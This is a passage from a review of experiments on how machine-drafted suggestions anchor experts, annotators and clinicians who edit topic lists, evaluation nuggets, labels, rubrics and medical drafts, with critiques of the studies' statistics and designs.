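The average speeds leave out the fourth expert, whom interruptions disturbed throughout this stage.

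Choi and colleagues link the faster work to heavier agreement with the model, but the individual results don't show a simple relationship. The third expert worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with the model hardly any more. The first expert agreed much more but worked only slightly faster. Each expert's two interviews were different, so some of these changes may come from the interviews rather than the suggestions.

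Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, and they report an extremely small p-value for the rise in agreement. That calculation treats each paragraph as a separate piece of evidence, although the same four people labelled them all. Agreement rose for all four people. If each person counts as one piece of evidence, that result would happen by chance one time in 16, assuming a rise and a fall are equally likely. The suggestions probably influenced the experts, but that doesn't mean they made the labels worse. Experts who work alone also overlook topics, and a good suggestion can remind them. Neither experiment had an independent set of correct labels to show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

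The two experts who worked with the model's suggestions questioned its general labels at first but became more comfortable with them over time. After the experiment, all four experts said they preferred to work with the model's recommendations, though some still worried about bias and over-reliance.

In the school plans experiment, the analysts labelled 12 new plans under all three conditions.

| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and the warning |
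|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's labels | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning reduced agreement with the model by only two percentage points. This result is a little more informative than the topic lists, since the same analysts worked with and without the warning. But they all worked alone first, then with suggestions, then with suggestions and the warning. By the last condition they had practised with the topic list on eight plans, which could explain why they were fastest then. They had also used the suggestions without a warning, and may have settled into a way of working.

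Practice is a less likely explanation for the rise in agreement with the model. Half of the experts in the policy experiment worked with suggestions first, and they also agreed with the model more when they had suggestions.

The effect of the warning also varied between analysts. One pair's agreement rose from 0.72 to 0.79 when the warning appeared, while another pair's fell from 0.69 to 0.59. The warning may help some analysts and not others, which an average over so few people could hide.

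Akter and colleagues also compared how often analysts used each of the 13 topics and found no significant differences between conditions. They infer that the analysts did not rely on the model too much, but the data cannot support such a firm conclusion. Analysts working alone found academic goals in about 35% of the passages. With suggestions, the estimate was 5 percentage points lower, with a margin of error from about 21 points lower to 10 points higher. More importantly, analysts who saw suggestions could have moved a topic to the passages the model had chosen, which would raise their agreement with the model without changing how often they used the topic.

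### Editing machine-drafted lists of facts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a long-standing series of public tests for search systems. In 2024, one part of TREC tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes an answer from them. NIST's assessors graded the answers against lists of "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. They marked each fact as vital or merely "okay". These lists resemble rubrics, with the facts as criteria and the labels as simple weights.

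*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 45 entries on 56 questions. For 36 questions, GPT-4o drafted 30 facts from documents that assessors had judged relevant, and an assessor then edited the draft with those documents at hand. For the other 20 questions, an assessor read the relevant documents and wrote up to 20 facts from scratch. No question had both kinds of list, so the two sets may differ because the questions differed. The questions came from real web searches on many subjects, and the assessors were not necessarily specialists in them.

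| | Edited drafts (36 questions) | Written from scratch (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of facts | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Average words per fact | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Facts marked vital | 61% | 59% |
| Assessor's time per question | about 1 hour | about 2.5 hours |

Unlike in the topic experiments, the edited lists were no shorter than the lists written from scratch. Assessors cut drafts of 30 facts to about 14, so they did not anchor on draft length. The aided policy experts also cut theirs, from 22 topics to 12. If insufficient adjustment alone explained how people edit lists, the final lists should have been closer in length to the drafts.

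A list can change length without gaining any new subjects, though. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints a draft and its edited version for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. Of the 18 facts in the edited version, eight repeat the draft's wording exactly, and nine are shortened versions or parts of drafted facts. For example, the assessor split "sold war captives, criminals, and debtors" into three facts. The remaining fact, about raids to capture slaves, is not in the printed draft, but it may have come from the longer draft the assessor used.

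The assessor edited a lot but, as far as the two lists show, added very little. The aided policy experts showed the same pattern. Neither list mentions the rulers who refused to take part, although one system's answer did. An answer about how rulers contributed may not need that fact, and one example cannot show what assessors usually do.

The assessors did not see which facts the model had labeled vital. This assessor kept eight facts word for word and labeled five of them differently from the model. For example, the model labeled "African rulers benefited from the slave trade" as vital, while the assessor labeled it as okay. Hiding the model's labels may therefore be a simple way to get independent ones, though nobody tested whether seeing the model's labels would have changed the assessor's.

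Both TREC papers argue that spending an hour per question shows assessors were not "rubber stamping" the drafts. The heavy editing supports this, but an anchored assessor could spend the whole hour improving the drafted facts without looking for others.

The time saved was substantial if the two sets of questions were equally difficult. Akter and colleagues found no saving when analysts built their topic lists. Analysts working alone averaged 384 seconds per plan, and those with a draft averaged about 382. The two analysts who were warned took about 126 seconds less, but with two people in each condition this difference was not statistically significant. Drafts may save more time when writing from scratch means condensing many documents, as it did at TREC.

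### How an edited list changes the results

The TREC comparison also shows how the choice of list might affect the ranking of systems. Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 entries with human lists and human grading, and again with a model writing the lists and doing the grading. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

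Tau was 0.887 for the questions with edited drafts and 0.727 for the questions with lists written from scratch. The 45 entries form 990 pairs, so, ignoring ties, the automatic method put about 56 pairs in the opposite order from the edited lists and about 135 from the lists written from scratch.

Rankings based on fewer questions are less stable, which explains some of this gap. When the researchers used only 20 of the questions with edited drafts, tau fell to 0.826, or about 86 reversed pairs. That still leaves a difference of about 49 pairs. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring might be the cause, because assessors who edited a draft produced lists more like the model's.

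Their figures allow another check, which compares lists on the same questions by the share of facts that a model found missing from the systems' answers.

| | Automatic list | Assessor's list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 questions with edited drafts | 50.9% | 54.1% | 3.2 points |
| 20 questions with lists from scratch | 47.1% | 57.8% | 10.7 points |

In both groups, answers missed more of the assessors' facts than of the model's, but the difference was much larger for lists written from scratch. Anchoring would produce this pattern. The competing systems used language models to write their answers, so they probably tended to mention the facts a model would list. Assessors working from scratch may have included more facts that models overlook.

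Another possible explanation is that facts written from scratch were longer, and an answer is less likely to contain every part of a longer fact. There were also few questions. I would not treat either comparison as proof that the edited lists had worse coverage, but both suggest it.

The drafts did not noticeably affect how assessors later decided which answers contained which facts. Assessors made these decisions without seeing any model output, and their agreement with a model's decisions followed a similar pattern for both kinds of list. Any influence the drafts had seems to have come through the choice and wording of the facts.

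If a human-edited rubric stays close to the model's draft, the two will agree partly because they share an origin. This is a problem for projects that use edited rubrics to check whether automatic ones are good enough. The tau of 0.887 may therefore overstate how well the automatic method reproduces human judgement, so the lower figure from lists written from scratch is safer to quote. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, goes further and argues that experts should choose the facts before seeing any suggestion, but presents only a prototype, with no experiment.

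However, the assessors' editing probably changed the grades as well as the wording of the lists. On individual questions, the fully automatic method ranked entries quite differently from the assessors, with an average tau of 0.49 for the questions with edited drafts. When the model graded answers with the assessors' edited lists instead of its own, the average rose to 0.66. Some of the improvement may come from the documents behind the lists, which human assessors chose for the edited lists and a model chose for the automatic ones.

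### Machine help with writing a rubric

None of these experts edited a rubric, and in October 2026 Tkachenko and colleagues still said that future research should examine how people and models can best build evaluations together. In the *iRULER* experiment, participants did write rubrics, each producing one for social media advertisements and one for students' public speaking. Nearly all of the participants were university students.

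All the participants started with a blank table and received feedback from GPT-4.1 on what they had written. The researchers divided them into three groups of 12, which differed in the kind of feedback:

- One group saw an overall score and a general comment, and could ask for suggestions in a chat window.
- Another saw scores on three criteria for a good rubric, with the same chat window.
- The *iRULER* group saw those scores and could click on them to find out why the rubric had not scored higher. They could also ask for an improved version of the whole rubric and adopt it with one click.

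The *iRULER* group's final rubrics scored 86.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.7 for the group with scores alone and 78.4 for the group with general comments. A second scoring method gave 83.1, 77.4 and 76.8 for the same groups, in that order. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

Language models awarded all of these scores. One of the two scoring methods used the criteria that had guided the *iRULER* group's feedback, so participants who followed that feedback were likely to score well. The other method did not use those criteria and still favoured *iRULER*, which makes the result more convincing. But participants could adopt a rubric that the model had written, which a model then judged. The researchers found that the model's scores agreed closely with those of two experienced English tutors, but the tutors scored essays, not rubrics.

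The experiment also had no group working without machine help, so it can show that detailed feedback works better than general comments, but not that machine help works better than none. Participants wrote something themselves before the model responded, so they had less chance to anchor on a draft than a specialist who starts from a finished one. The result is encouraging for tools that criticise a person's rubric, but it provides little evidence about tools that write the rubric first.

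A well-written rubric can also produce worse grading. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a language model expanded and rephrased experts' criteria. Agreement between automatic and human grading fell by 15% to 20% with the rewritten criteria, whereas adding short, concrete examples to criteria improved it. The *iRULER* experiment counted descriptive language among its three criteria for a good rubric, so a model judging by those criteria might have preferred the longer wording.

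## Experiments in which annotators correct machine-suggested labels

The experiments on topic lists had only two experts in each condition, partly because writing a list takes hours. Pre-labels are labels a model suggests for items such as comments, images or words in a sentence. Checking one takes about a minute, so hundreds of people can take part, and researchers can assign them to conditions at random. Everyone chooses from the same options, so nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Researchers can also choose which suggestions will be wrong.

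### Suggested labels for conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid online workers to label 200 excerpts from group conversations about the COVID-19 pandemic in New York. The workers had 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision, and could tick as many as applied. A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels from GPT-4, each in a different format:

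- a line of text headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlighting on the suggested options in the form itself

Five people in each group labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, another language model. They also ran the control and plain-text versions on conversations from Boston.

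Seven sets of 200 excerpts, with five people labelling each excerpt, come to 7,000 annotations, which 350 people could complete at 20 excerpts each. Schroeder and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350 people, but the longer version of the paper gives 410. According to the longer version, the researchers reassigned some tasks and some people labelled fewer than 20 excerpts, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

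Suggestions did not make workers faster, contrary to a prediction the researchers had registered before collecting data. Workers spent 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. The aided groups were also asked to rate the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time.

Aided workers on the New York excerpts felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Their results on built-in test questions did not differ significantly from the control group's, and the overall failure rate was 11.6%. These questions had fairly obvious answers, so they could detect inattention but not a subtler loss of judgement.

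Seeing GPT-4's suggested labels made annotators much more likely to choose them. For the New York excerpts, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels in the control group, which did not see them, and between 81% and 87% in the groups that did. All five annotators chose the model's label in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% with highlighting.

Majority voting makes the effect of suggested labels look larger than it was for each person. If the chance that one worker chooses a suggested label rises from 45% to 70%, and workers decide independently, the chance that at least three out of five choose it rises from 41% to 84%. Suggestions might therefore influence a single specialist editing a rubric less than they changed the majority vote.

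Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many labels they adopted. This fits anchoring better than automation bias, which should depend on what people believe about the source. The test is weak, though, because workers who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that a machine produced them, or trusted the source without knowing what it was.

### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

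Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as an answer key for the models. They calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found). GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Each model's labels were the same both times, so the scores rose only because the answer key changed.

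In the control group's labels, only 4 excerpts showed someone basing a health decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, 19 did, so a reader would conclude that this motive was one of the more common ones rather than a rare one.

Like the topic experiments, this one had no independent set of correct labels, so it cannot show whether the aided labels were worse.

An older paper, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), did compare quality. It studied five students who had trained for two months and then spent five months labelling grammar. For each word in a sentence, the annotator identifies the word it depends on and the relation between them. The researchers obtained three draft annotations for each of 360 sentences, one from a student and one from each of two automatic parsers, Turbo and RBG. Three other students each corrected one draft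 without knowing its source. The researchers assigned these roles at random for each sentence.

The corrected versions then served as answer keys for both parsers. Each score is the percentage of words for which the parser got both the link and the relation right.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a student's draft | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's draft | 89.2% | 84.9% |
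| Corrected from RBG's draft | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored about equally against the human-drafted key, but each clearly outscored the other when the key came from its own draft. Each also scored higher against the other parser's key than against the human-drafted one, because the parsers tended to make some of the same choices. Language models show a similar pattern. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the score was 0.62, well above either model's score against the control group.

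The fifth student ranked the versions wherever they differed, again without knowing their sources. These judges preferred the human-drafted version in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. So the parsers' drafts lowered quality, but by less than they raised the parsers' scores. The human-drafted and Turbo-drafted keys differed on the links of 444 words out of about 7,000. If the judges were always right, the Turbo-drafted key had about 124 more wrong links, just under 2% of the words. By comparison, Turbo's score for links alone rose by 4.6 percentage points.

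Most of the harm came from labels that only one parser had proposed. When a reviewer approved one of these and it differed from the human version, judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the same label, that figure was 52% to 58%. A rubric project could have two models draft criteria and ask the specialist to check most carefully those that appear in only one draft. This would not help with criteria that both models leave out.

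The students had to approve each word by deleting a mark beside it, a step the researchers added to stop people from passing over the draft. The effect remained, but the experiment had no version without the mark, so the mark may still have reduced it.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of quality

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how a machine draft can affect agreement between reviewers, which projects often use to check quality. Annotators labelled English social media comments about housing for how concerned the writer was, what affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things better or worse. The same annotators did one round unaided and corrected a language model's pre-labels in a later round.

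Agreement was much higher in the round with pre-labels than in the unaided round. The annotators also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way, so differences between the two sets of comments probably don't explain these changes. Practice could explain some of the rise in agreement, because the unaided round came first. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-labels make annotators' judgements converge and reduce the differences between their perspectives.

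Agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question about each of 100 comments. Working alone, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of the comments and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Now a model that is right 70% of the time labels the comments first. Each reviewer accepts the model's label without thinking on a random 70% of the comments and decides alone on the rest. Each reviewer's accuracy is now

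$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.73$$

Both reviewers copy the model on 49% of the comments, where they always agree. On 42%, one copies and the other decides alone, and they agree 62% of the time. On the remaining 9%, both decide alone and agree 68% of the time, as before. In total, they agree on

$$0.49 + 0.42 \times 0.62 + 0.09 \times 0.68 \approx 0.81$$

So agreement rises from 68% to 81% while accuracy falls from 80% to 73%. The table repeats the calculation for better models and adds the score each model would get if a project used one reviewer's labels as the answer key.

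| Model's true accuracy | Each reviewer's accuracy with the draft | Agreement between reviewers with the draft | Model's score against an unaided reviewer | Model's score against an aided reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73% | 81% | 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 68% | 90% |
| 90% | 87% | 86% | 74% | 92% |

Agreement rises in every row, whether the draft makes reviewers more or less accurate. The aided scores are also nearly the same for all three models, so a project that relied on those scores could hardly tell a poor drafting model from a good one.

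Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, a method for deciding when to accept a label, identify conditions under which repeated inspections cannot distinguish a correct label from a wrong one supported by a shared bias. They also establish when a new label can distinguish the two. A second expert who reads an edited rubric is inspecting it again, while an expert who writes criteria without seeing the draft provides something closer to a new label.

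An answer key can favour a model even when nobody has edited that model's output. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with help from an image classifier. The classifier was trained on other X-rays from the same public collection. If the collection's labels systematically missed mild disease, the classifier would learn to miss it too, and a student who accepted its mistake would be marked correct.

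The students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with the classifier's help. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays independently and put 23 of the 50 in an uncertain category. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The size of the apparent benefit therefore depended on whose labels were used for scoring. The classifier may still have helped, since a real benefit is harder to detect with fewer images. The three readers also often disagreed with one another before they discussed the difficult cases.

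### What makes people correct a wrong suggestion

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with definite answers. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, supposedly from an AI system, for a particular year and type of emission, and the worker marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied three things:

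- whether workers who rejected a figure also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would receive a bonus

They measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

Workers rejected significantly fewer suggestions when they had to do the extra work of entering a replacement than when they only had to mark the figure as wrong. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, a net gain of about one table for every seven workers. The difference in accuracy was not significant in a regression that controlled for age, attitudes and other factors.

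Rubric editing has the same imbalance, because a specialist can accept the ibuprofen criterion by doing nothing but has to write a new sentence to correct it. In the emissions task, annotators' reluctance to make corrections did little harm because it also prevented needless changes. It could do more harm in a rubric, where one dangerous criterion matters more than several unnecessary edits. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first rejects.

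The quality of the first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on any measure. This counts against the idea that reviewers quickly decide whether to trust a model and then stop checking. But workers who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious, and ten tables may be too few for complacency to develop, as it might in a specialist who has approved two hundred good drafts.

The bonus made no meaningful difference either, just as payment did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. But the bonus was small. Workers earned £1.95 for the task, and one in ten received an extra 75 pence, an average of 7.5 pence each. The result is weak evidence of how incentives would affect a specialist whose professional reputation depends on the rubric.

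Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the labelling task, 1,230 of the workers completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes, so some related trait, such as a habit of checking things, could explain the difference.

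The mix of suggestions also favoured sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a worker would have scored 57% by rejecting everything, not far below the actual average, and 43% by accepting everything. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches an extra 10% of errors and wrongly rejects an extra 5% of correct items. On the seven tables, this reviewer would correct 0.4 more errors and make 0.15 more mistakes. On a rubric with 19 good criteria and one bad one, they would correct 0.1 more errors and make 0.95 more mistakes. Needless edits to a rubric are often harmless, since the new wording may be just as good, but scepticism is less useful when most of the draft is right.

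How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, yet most workers missed the errors they needed the rules to catch. People are good at comparing a suggestion with something in front of them but much worse at noticing that it fails a test they have to apply themselves. This difference should be smaller for specialists working in their own field, because they already know what to check for. A doctor, for example, knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. The difference could grow again for flaws in rubric design, such as a criterion that combines two requirements, because many specialists have little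 experience writing rubrics.

Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with right ones, so a project could not find the wrong suggestions by looking for tables that took longer.

The experiment can show which conditions led people to correct more errors. It had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better by reading the tables themselves.

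### From labels to criteria

A rubric's weights and importance ratings are the parts that most resemble labels. An expert on XpertBench who marks a criterion Essential, Important or Optional is choosing from a fixed set, much as the annotators in these experiments did. If the draft already contains a rating, the specialist will probably keep it more often than they would have chosen it on their own. The TREC organisers avoided this by hiding the model's ratings from their assessors.

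Correcting a suggested label is only partly like editing a drafted criterion. An annotator who is unsure about a label has to keep it or replace it, but a specialist can also narrow, split or rewrite a criterion, and can make a small change that leaves the main problem in place. The number of labels annotators accept is therefore not a direct guide to the number of criteria specialists would leave unedited.

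Most of the participants were online workers with no special knowledge, and Schroeder and colleagues expect that specialists might resist suggestions more. The grammar students are closer to specialists because they had months of training, and they still anchored on the parsers' drafts. The policy experts who assigned topics to interviews also seemed to anchor, judging by their agreement with the model.

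The TREC figures suggest that answers written by language models may do better on lists edited from a model's draft. The parser experiment shows that a draft can also favour the model that produced it, and so change a ranking. None of these experiments tested this with rubrics, but a project can reduce the risk by not ranking a model on criteria that the same model drafted.

When a shared draft raises agreement, the project also loses information. Two doctors who write rubrics separately may disagree about whether a reply must mention alcohol, and the project team can then see that the criterion needs discussion. If both start from a draft that omits alcohol, they may agree on a rubric without it, and nobody will notice that the criterion needed discussion.

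Most labelling tasks have no equivalent of a missing criterion, because every item already has a place for an answer. The closest are tasks in which several labels can apply and annotators may overlook some. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled what a sentence reveals about its speaker, and an expert re-examined items on which people and a model had disagreed. The original annotators had rarely applied a wrong label (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels), but they had often missed labels that applied (recall was frequently around 0.5). The model supplied some of the missing labels, such as "vegetarian" for the Italian sentence "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

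Recall was probably better on the full set of sentences, because the expert checked mainly the disputed ones. Even so, the pattern suggests that people overlook things more often than they assert something false, and that a model's suggestions can supply some of what they miss. The annotators also had an easier search than a rubric editor does, because they could check whether each of nine named labels applied.

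## Experiments with clinicians and other experts: wrong drafts and time pressure

Most people in the labelling experiments had no special knowledge of the material, whereas clinicians know their subject, and a mistake they let through can injure someone. Researchers have tested clinicians with drafted messages, reports and notes containing known errors, and with wrong suggestions about scans.

### Drafted replies to patients

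Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that resembles editing the warfarin rubric. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before "sending" it.

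According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the four, and only one physician caught them all. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- a misspelt medicine name
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
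- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The spelling mistake and the vaccination advice are inaccuracies, because the text itself is wrong. The other two errors are closer to omissions, because the patient needed a warning to get help quickly. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, so physicians missed omissions and inaccuracies at about the same rate.

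The theories in the earlier section predicted that reviewers would find wrong statements more easily than gaps. These results don't support that prediction, but four messages are too few to be strong evidence against it. The ketoacidosis draft also gave the physicians a clue that a rubric lacking the liver criterion would not, because it included a wrong explanation they could disagree with.

For each flawed draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit does not show that the person found the error.

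After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. These ratings are understandable given that the average physician corrected only about 1.3 of the four errors. If they noticed no others, 93% of the drafts would have seemed sound to them, when only 78% were. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant, although they did not vary the number of errors to test this.

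The physicians let serious errors through, but all of them saw the drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of those errors the drafts caused. For example, it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis while writing their own reply.

### How a draft changes what doctors write

For *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six radiation oncologists answer messages from invented cancer patients as they normally would, without a draft. The oncologists then edited GPT-4's replies until they considered them acceptable to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages in each stage.

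The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited drafts. Two other physicians sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories. The edited drafts had much the same mix of content as the unedited ones, with no significant difference, but a clearly different mix from the doctors' own replies.

The drafts were more likely than the doctors' own replies to educate the patient at length, suggest self-care and include a plan in case things changed. The doctors' replies were more likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next.

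That second group of subjects matters a lot for safety. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors thought the draft risked severe harm if sent unedited, and in one they thought it risked death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it. A rubric edited from a similar draft might have many criteria about education but lack the criterion "tells the patient to come in today".

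Some of the change probably came from doctors having less to type rather than from a change in their judgement. A doctor with a full inbox writes 34 words because there is no time to write 160, and may be glad to keep a useful paragraph that a machine has already written. A specialist who has an hour for a rubric has less reason to be brief.

The doctors also agreed with one another much more when they edited drafts, with kappa rising from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues present this as a possible gain in consistency, but warn that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. Nobody scored the replies against an independent standard, so it's unclear which happened.

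In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes, which summarise a hospital visit, for 50 cases. After an hour's break, they edited a model's drafts for the same cases. Three senior doctors then scored the quality of every note from 1 to 5 without knowing how it was produced.

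| | Written unaided | Model's draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes shared more wording with the drafts than with the physicians' own notes. This mostly benefited the patients here, because the drafts were more complete and correct than what the physicians wrote alone. Editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and correct. These differences were small, though. When the researchers counted only each assessor's first rating of each case, the edited notes scored significantly higher than the unaided ones only on usefulness.

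The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. The physicians already knew the cases by the second session, which probably explains part of the drop.

Song and colleagues audited the drafts for naturally occurring errors instead of planting any. They found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, but the least experienced left it in.

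The audit also found six omissions. The physicians' unaided notes left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases, which the researchers take as a sign that the missing details were minor. That may be right, but the other 15 notes included the item. The researchers did not check whether the edited notes included it, so they can't tell whether the draft made physicians forget it.

### Reports and notes with planted errors

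Many radiologists write reports by starting from a template that describes a normal scan and changing whatever isn't normal. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) compared this with editing an AI draft. One qualified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, using the template for half and a draft for the other half. GPT-4 produced the drafts from the scans' original reports, and in half the cases the researchers had it insert one to three errors.

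An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. There were about 8 in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435.

This result is much more encouraging than Biro's, but it comes from three readers and fewer than 20 errors, so it can't rule out substantial harm. Four of the seven authors also worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI. Nobody wrote from scratch, because even the template was a draft, and it was wrong wherever the patient was ill.

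The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI drafts, whether or not it was real. The highlighting would have drawn attention to invented findings but could not mark missing ones.

Even so, radiologists might do better than the physicians answering messages, because they have to examine the scan to sign the report and so form a view that doesn't depend on the draft. Someone editing a rubric forms such a view only if they first read the patient's question and work out what a good answer needs.

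People also catch more errors when finding errors is the task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test in which radiologists checked 200 reports seeded with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Biro's physicians caught about a third, but their task was to answer patients. A project could therefore try asking its specialists to find what is wrong with a rubric, rather than to approve or improve it. In ordinary editing, specialists would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the radiologists did, because they aren't specifically looking for mistakes.

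Omissions look much harder to find when reviewers have nothing to compare the text with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The paper's best automatic checkers found 24.6% to 36.9%, so a second model would not reliably catch what the physicians missed.

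A rubric editor is in much the same position. Physicians did better on omissions in other experiments because, according to the paper, the tasks were easier.

Checking drafts is still useful. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Does experience protect?

The best-known test of how experience affects automation bias is a mammogram experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust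 in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a separate experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, on scans of blood vessels in the brain. They worked with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | False-alarm scans rated normal, without AI | False-alarm scans rated normal, with AI |
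|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced readers were less than 3 percentage points better than the least experienced when the mammogram suggestions were right, but almost 26 points better when the suggestions were wrong. A rubric project that tests its specialists only on good drafts could therefore miss the difference between a strong reviewer and a weak one, and would have to plant some errors to detect it.

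Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only against the false aneurysms. This may be because the two experiments used different kinds of mistakes. The published examples of false aneurysms were harmless variations in the blood vessels, which an experienced reader has probably seen many times. Mammogram categories are a matter of degree, so a suggestion one step away from the right answer can look reasonable. If this explanation is right, a doctor should have little trouble rejecting the ibuprofen criterion but more trouble noticing that a criterion worth 2 points ought to be worth 4.

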